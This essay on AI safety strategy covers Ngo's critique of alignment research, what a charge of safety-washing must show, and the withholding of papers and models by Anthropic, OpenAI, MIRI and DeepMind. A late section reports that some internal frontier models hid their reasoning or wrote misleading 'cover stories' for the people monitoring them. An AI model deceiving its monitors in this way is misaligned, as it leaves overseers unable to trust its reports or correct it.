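Ngo's complaint about Anthropic starts with its first paper, in which Askell and colleagues proposed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. He thinks they had no assistant whose behaviour needed correcting, so they invented one to have something to align. He also thinks "harmless" mostly meant politically acceptable, because the main examples in the company's next paper on the assistant involved gender bias, insulting words for mentally ill people and gay marriage. That describes only part of the work, since Constitutional AI, published later the same year, also dealt with requests for help with hacking.

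Ngo adds that a principled way for people to verify what AI systems do was supposed to follow RLHF, but this "next thing" never came. Instead, Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to models. This criticism is broadly fair, although critique models did help people find errors.

Ngo makes at least one factual error. He argues that supervised training could not have replaced RLHF, citing the finding that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to one over 100 times larger. He says the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but it was the original GPT-3, which had none. OpenAI's comparison with a supervised model of the same size still supports him, but less strongly. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please those same labellers, Ngo accepted that accounting for this could make the effect much smaller. He also withdrew a claim about Dario Amodei's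 handling of the scaling-laws paper after readers produced evidence against it.

Ngo still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, but he wants researchers to give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He wants them to seek a deep scientific understanding instead, and to choose projects as if many other people would copy their choice. He also wants them to state publicly which beliefs a big decision rests on, and to admit when one turns out to be false. He compares claims that a project helps "on the margin" to an investor's plan to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts, which could work but makes the bubble bigger.

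### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed reply in the discussion below Ngo's essay. He said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he did not think Ngo had shown that they had. Marks argued that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, so he expects almost any progress on alignment to make models easier to sell. He therefore sees that effect as little evidence that alignment research made things worse.

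Marks also listed ways the present could be worse. Models might not write out their reasoning in readable language, or they might be useless for tasks with no checkable answer, including investigating other models. They might also cause far more havoc, which he thinks they are already capable of. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of it down to luck. He said a proper answer would require estimating what would have happened otherwise, which he does not believe anyone can do reliably.

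This leaves a gap in Ngo's argument. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the people Ngo criticises already accept that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but believe the benefits of their work outweigh that harm. To show that they reasoned badly by their own standards, he would have to compare the harm with the benefits. Ngo answered that the quality of their reasoning can be judged separately. He noted that Christiano's defence of RLHF did not originally mention ChatGPT, and took this as a sign that Christiano was defending his past self. A further commenter thought deep disagreement about strategy explained most of what Ngo blamed on self-deception.

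His history shows that calling a project alignment research is no guide to its effects. It is less convincing as evidence that the distinction itself has lost its meaning, because researchers can still measure how a particular technique affects a model's safety and capabilities. The label is mainly a problem when people rely on it instead of measuring those effects.

Marks conceded some of the criticism. He said alignment work on Anthropic's products often substitutes for capabilities work, in that researchers with no special interest in safety could do it. He also now publishes less, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable. Ngo had compared AI companies to the great powers before the First World War, and Marks suggested that safety researchers might resemble medics or, more contentiously, engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing this will also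 help their army fight. Ngo liked the second comparison. In his version, the people who campaigned to prevent the war have ended up designing the guns, and can no longer tell which of them are sincere.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, raised a practical difficulty with Ngo's advice. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as letting them write down intermediate thoughts, but left the ideas unpublished because they would advance capabilities. The group received almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit expects most people in that position to come to believe that the better-paid work is harmless or even helpful.

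The dispute became more pointed when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. In a comment on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, someone who appears to be Ngo called the move sad and disappointing. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with low integrity.

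### What an accusation of safety-washing must show

Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum began to use "safety-washing" around 2022, by analogy with greenwashing, as when a hotel asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet and saves money on laundry. The writers worried that an AI company could choose whichever notion of safety was most convenient, or publicise a safety team that had little power. People might then take jobs at a harmful company or feel reassured when they shouldn't, and the company would have less reason to reduce the risk. In 2024 *Safetywashing* extended the word to benchmarks that mostly track capabilities.

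A forum reader objected early on, with good reason, that people could use "safety-washing" to attack anyone whose approach they dislike. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but experts disagree about what makes AI safe. Someone who doubts that AI threatens human survival may sincerely regard making a model less biased as safety work. One remedy is to use narrower terms, such as "existential safety" for work on preventing human extinction.

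To be more than an insult, the accusation has to establish three things:

1. The speaker made a misleading claim about safety.
2. The speaker benefited from it, for instance through sales, recruitment or lighter regulation.
3. The work behind the claim did little for safety.

If nobody made a misleading claim, the work may just be poor research, and the company may only have exaggerated if the work greatly improved safety. The test doesn't require a deliberate lie, since people can mislead others after persuading themselves. This is easy to do because "alignment" has different senses. A company that calls its chatbot aligned may be right that the chatbot follows the company's rules, while a reader thinks the company means its future systems will be safe.

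A commenter on Ngo's essay, who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy department from 2018, described what looks like a clear case of safety-washing. When anyone asked researchers about existential risk, the guidance was to dismiss the topic as science fiction and say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because a team of experts was working on it. Nobody knew how to make a very capable system safe by design, but the answer protected the company's reputation. The safety team did real research, but citing the team in this way discouraged other staff from discussing the risk. The commenter said that months of internal campaigning changed the guidance, and that the resistance came from middle management rather than the top.

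### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that date. AI companies' computing power grows fast, so an amount fixed in this way can become a small share of the total. A company that had 100 units when it made such a promise and 1,000 units two years later could keep its word with 20 units, which would then be 2% of its total.

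Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that the team never received its promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

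If Fortune's sources are right, the pledge meets the first two conditions. It gave the public and potential recruits a false idea of how much computing power OpenAI would devote to the problem, and it probably helped the company's reputation and hiring. It may have been sincere in July 2023, but by the following spring managers refusing the team's requests had reason to know it was misleading. The third condition is harder to meet, because OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI helped pay for Sun and colleagues' study of judges trained on easy problems, and Leike co-wrote the papers on CriticGPT and prover–verifier games. The accusation therefore fits the pledge much better than it fits the team's research.

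### Resignations and Bengio's appeal

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (RTL Today, 2026) describes a series of resignations from major AI companies around that time, with warnings of threats to human life. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken", and also carried OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

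*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter adds that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Coxon's charge is recklessness. Hubinger's frank answer doesn't rebut that charge, but it makes it harder to add one of safety-washing, because he did not tell the public that the problem was under control. Robinson's complaint is closer to a charge of safety-washing, since a company makes claims about safety in its safety reports, but a remark about culture doesn't identify a misleading claim.

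Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, went further in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (8 October 2026). He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had played down the danger for years because he loved the research, and said he could no longer do so after ChatGPT. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

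Bengio also described an appearance before the UN Security Council at which Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own. He thinks they don't act on their words, because their companies have given safety research a lower priority while hurrying towards AI that can improve itself. He comes close to accusing them of safety-washing, by gaining public trust through misleading expressions of concern. To prove it, he would need figures for what the companies spend on safety, and he gives none in the letter. He also has an interest of his own, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal that tries to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he wrote that it lacked time and people.

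The companies usually answer that someone less careful, in China or at a rival firm, would otherwise build such systems first. Bengio rejects this because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build them safely. In 2023, Anthropic instead argued that many safety problems appear only in the most powerful models, so cautious researchers who work only with much weaker ones would learn about these problems too slowly. That is a reason for some safety researchers to have access to the strongest models, but a weaker reason for them to work for the companies if outsiders can get the same access.

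Marks had already accepted part of Bengio's position in his exchange with Ngo. He thought it plausible that some safety researchers should leave AI developers for independent evaluators or government institutes, depending on the person. He also thought that staying to influence a company from within was a weak plan, because employees will lose their leverage as AI does more of the research. Whether a researcher should leave depends largely on the job. Someone who makes a product's behaviour more agreeable is probably easy to replace, so safety would suffer little if they left. But looking for deception in unreleased models may be work that nobody outside the company can do.

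## Holding back papers and models

Researchers who fear that their work speeds up AI can keep some of their results private instead of leaving the field. How much this achieves depends on what they withhold. A laboratory can withhold at least four things: a method, the data behind it, access to the finished model, and the news that something is possible.

| Withheld | What rivals lack | What outside safety researchers lack |
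|---|---|---|
| Method | A recipe they could copy | The means to repeat the training and study its faults |
| Data | Examples that are expensive to collect | A record of what people rewarded, mistakes included |
| Model access | A product to imitate, and outputs to train on | The chance to test the model |
| Demonstration | Evidence that the work is worth paying for | Early warning of what models can do |

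Keeping a training method secret gains little time once rivals know it exists. OpenAI withheld only the method and data for o1. Anyone could still see that a model trained to reason at length did much better at mathematics, and four months later DeepSeek published its own method.

Demonstrations are also the hardest of the four to hold back. Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, tried to do so with a written policy. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers "infohazards", meaning information that would bring AGI closer if it spread. Staff may not reveal a new technique for training networks faster. They also may not reveal that Conjecture is interested in using a technique that is already public, because that would draw attention to the technique.

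The policy also includes a calculation of the risk of leaks. If each of $n$ people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability $p$, the chance that nothing leaks is $p^n$. With 30 people, that is 74% if each is 99% reliable and 21% if each is 95% reliable. With 1,000 people, it is only 37% even if each is 99.9% reliable. For this reason, Conjecture restricts its most sensitive projects to named individuals, and a large laboratory can't expect its staff to hide an impressive model for long.

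### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and kept it for safety research instead of turning it into a chatbot. It explained in March 2023 that it tried to be careful about demonstrating the capabilities of the most advanced models, even when it didn't publish how it had achieved them.

Anthropic was much more open about how it trained models to behave. In April 2022 it published its RLHF method and released data in which people compared answers for helpfulness. It published Constitutional AI that December. The company generally withheld its capabilities research. According to a company statement quoted in a LessWrong thread, *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, no subject was automatically safe to publish. Anthropic weighed each release's benefit to safety against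 the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review for difficult cases.

Critics of RLHF think this policy released the wrong work. If feedback training made language models sell, Anthropic was publishing the methods that a rival would most want. The RLHF paper is fairly easy to defend, since OpenAI had described InstructGPT a month earlier. The data may have been more useful than the paper to developers who couldn't afford labellers. Constitutional AI is harder to defend because it was new and made labelling cheaper. In the same 2023 statement, Anthropic predicted that AI would help speed up AI research, and gave its own reduced dependence on human feedback as an early sign. On the other hand, a method for making models less harmful does little good if only one company can use it.

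Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. It said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would reveal less. In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to join the race once someone else had started it. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

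Holding Claude back could have delayed the start of the public race by little more than a few months. Even if Claude was ready in March 2022, ChatGPT came out only eight months later, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to build a product. If releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by weeks, as Christiano and Habryka estimated, this delay may have set AGI back by even less. Waiting plausibly cost Anthropic business, given how quickly ChatGPT grew, though nobody can say how many of ChatGPT's users would have chosen Claude.

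The delay may also have been partly self-defeating. One LessWrong commenter had heard that word of Claude's abilities reached OpenAI employees, and guessed there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. OpenAI also had its own reasons to build a chatbot, including the instruction-following models it was already selling. Another participant replied that OpenAI might well have felt pressure from Anthropic, but that releasing ChatGPT was still OpenAI's decision. This participant ranked the options from the one that speeds up AI least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it in public, and selling it. If the rumour is true, Anthropic meant to keep Claude secret, but a competitor heard about it anyway.

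### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Several people came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models better than everyone else's. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly understood this to be an explicit policy. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that he discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 and got the same impression. As he understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier in order to study them, but would release only its second-best ones and would wait for another company to release a better model before catching up. A critic of Anthropic later reported that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had understood the same thing.

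Nothing Anthropic wrote in 2023 is as definite as this. It said it did not wish to "advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but gave this as its reason for not publishing capabilities research. It said it must make every effort to prevent safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but immediately added that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the most advanced ones. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. A company could keep such a commitment while leading the field.

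For a while Anthropic's releases fitted both accounts. Claude 2 could take in much longer texts than its rivals but was clearly weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the state of the art. People who remembered a promise thought the company had broken it, or at least quietly dropped it.

Some employees answered that Anthropic had never committed to staying behind. They thought it might have been a working priority a couple of years earlier, but not a policy. Someone active in the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed recalled the company's staff saying they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, and thought it had always been clear that these were general thoughts about strategy. Another participant said a different employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022, but the two participants could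 not agree on whether that employee had meant a commitment.

At least two people got the same specific impression from Amodei, which makes mishearing less likely. But we can't tell from their reports whether he promised too much, spoke loosely or later changed his mind. Which of these happened makes little difference to rivals, because a private assurance puts no pressure on them to slow down. It matters more to the investors and staff who chose Anthropic partly because of the assurance and had nothing in writing to hold the company to.

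### The scaling policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company expects to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing the second on its own because the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had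 not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes when the company would still hold back. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead.
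- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose instead that a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic has no significant lead and not all its competitors are careful, so it has made no promise to wait. The company gave this same situation as its reason for the change. According to Anthropic's record of the policy's versions, it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

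Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset at the loss of hard commitments, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that people could easily have thought the company was committing itself irrevocably. As in the dispute about the frontier, supporters heard a firmer promise than the company thought it had made, though this time everyone can check the text.

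Anthropic stopped promising to hold back alone in the same month that Amodei gave his account of holding back Claude. A good argument for the revision is that a promise to pause alone does little if the company would abandon it under pressure, while a conditional promise might give competitors a reason to improve. But a conditional promise works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. The first version was valuable because it didn't depend on other companies.

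### Secrecy for safety and for competition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment long before large language models, went much further than Anthropic. In its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

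MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make the alignment problem easier to state, and it could not tell in advance what else they might be good for. It illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to share. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI in ways that took years to appear. MIRI thought this called for long delays before publishing. It also noted that the danger would be smaller if AGI was already close, because there would be less time for anyone to turn its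 ideas into capabilities.

The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. MIRI's staff reported that they shied away from ideas that might have implications for capabilities, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everybody knew the discussions would stay private. Under the policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. MIRI also thought its half-finished ideas would be of little use to outsiders. That may have been true, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to judge whether the research was making progress.

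Conjecture was more systematic. It labels each project secret, private or public, and any technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret by default. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. The company considered asking Christiano and Wentworth, among others. It fires anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers. It also lists the policy's drawbacks, which are considerable for a small field. People do better alignment research when they can ask many others about it, and Conjecture estimates that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because they contribute to other people's thinking. It published the policy partly so that others could hold it to account. It later said that many organisations had praised the policy but none had publicly committed to a similar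 one.

Google DeepMind's rules look similar from outside. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The story's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

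A six-month embargo slows a competitor by the same amount whether the company imposing it fears extinction or a loss of market share. If MIRI's silence slowed AI down, then DeepMind's did too, and probably by more, since DeepMind has more that its rivals could use. Secrecy by itself is no evidence of a safety motive, because a company that wanted only to win would also keep its best training methods private.

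Conjecture's policy restricts only information that would advance AGI, and expressly does not cover information that would merely embarrass the company. By contrast, DeepMind's scientists found it particularly hard to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products, according to Nolan's account of the Financial Times report. A paper about a model's weaknesses gives rivals little help in building a better one, but outside safety researchers need it, so a lab that kept secrets for the sake of safety would publish it quickly.

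By this test, Anthropic's early policy looks partly sincere, because the company published methods that competitors could use and reported the methods' faults. But it also used the capabilities research it kept private in a product it sells, so the policy suited its business too.

A company may also lose staff because of its secrecy. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that DeepMind accounted for 49% of hires for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki thinks the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. The rules' effect is hard to separate from the other reasons staff gave, such as rivals' large cash offers and the prospect of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which doesn't generally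 publish its capabilities research either.

### Mythos and its rivals

By 2026 the best models had capabilities that worried governments, and companies began to withhold access to them more deliberately. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the software industry needed time to prepare.

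The lead did not last long. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that Britain's AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and that anybody could already use GPT-5.5. AISI's finding came 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, though the network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

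In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview did somewhat better than GPT-5.5. It completed that simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also regards such abilities as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a rival will match Mythos without copying it, by making its own models better at ordinary work. Withholding access can't prevent that, but it can give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool, and even three weeks is useful. This is a good reason to restrict Mythos, but it is unrelated to slowing AI down.

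Anthropic next withheld an ability instead of a model. *Behold Mythos!* describes June's public model, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as identical apart from the limits on what Fable's users can do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two further public versions that soon followed. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report. By the start of September, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly soon and to limit only its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

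### Models that stay inside

A company can use a model internally without releasing it to the public. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it, and that staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to sell.

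A company's internal use of a model may affect the speed of AI progress more than the model's release date does. The Claude of 2022 was probably too weak to help much with building its successor, so Anthropic lost customers by withholding it and gained little except research. But a model that writes code and produces training data helps its owner build the next one even if the public cannot use it. A company that withholds such a model continues to speed up its own work while denying its rivals a product to imitate.

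Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources for the November report on internal models that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI consider unsafe to release. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees feared executives would put profit first.

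An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve its security. Unreleased models have indeed caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Delaying pretraining also restrains a company more than delaying a release, since it can't use a model it hasn't trained.

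Both companies have publicized what their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These demonstrations gave the world the mathematics and also showed every competitor that the next generation of models would be worth the money. In 2023, Anthropic had said it would be careful about this kind of demonstration.

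### When rivals are close

A laboratory that withholds something delays its arrival only until the next laboratory releases the equivalent. As a rough illustration, suppose that $n$ rivals will each be ready at some random point in the coming year, independently of one another, and that none of them holds back. The average wait for the first of them, in months, is

$$\frac{12}{n+1}$$

The formula gives an average delay of six months with one rival, three months with three rivals and one month with eleven. It is crude, but the two best-documented cases fit it. In 2022 few companies could have released a good chatbot, and Anthropic's restraint may have delayed such a release by a few months. In 2026 a model comparable to Mythos was on general sale within about three weeks of the Mythos announcement.

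Withholding a paper or model delays others for longer if rivals hold back too, which Anthropic's conditional commitments are meant to encourage. The delay is also longer if nobody else is looking for the same method. MIRI's secrecy met this second condition better than Anthropic's did, because few others were working on MIRI's questions. But MIRI's results might not have sped up AI even if it had published them.

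Withholding a model tends to hurt outside safety researchers more than competitors. A rival that can't use Mythos still has its own frontier model to experiment on, whereas an academic who studies deception usually has none. Ordinary customer access would meet only part of outside researchers' needs, since Anthropic itself argues that interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning research require developing the models in-house. Withholding methods for training larger or more efficient models usually hurts competitors more, because they could use the methods at once, while few outside researchers could afford to use them.

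A laboratory that wanted to slow its rivals without slowing safety research would therefore keep such methods private and let vetted outsiders study its strongest models. Anthropic's current policy partly follows this approach. The reports it publishes every three to six months must cover internal models that pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research. Anthropic also aims to have independent reviewers examine these reports, and lets them publish their disagreements if they reveal nothing confidential. A reviewer who only reads a report about a model still knows less than one who can test it, particularly if the model gives its monitors false explanations of its actions.
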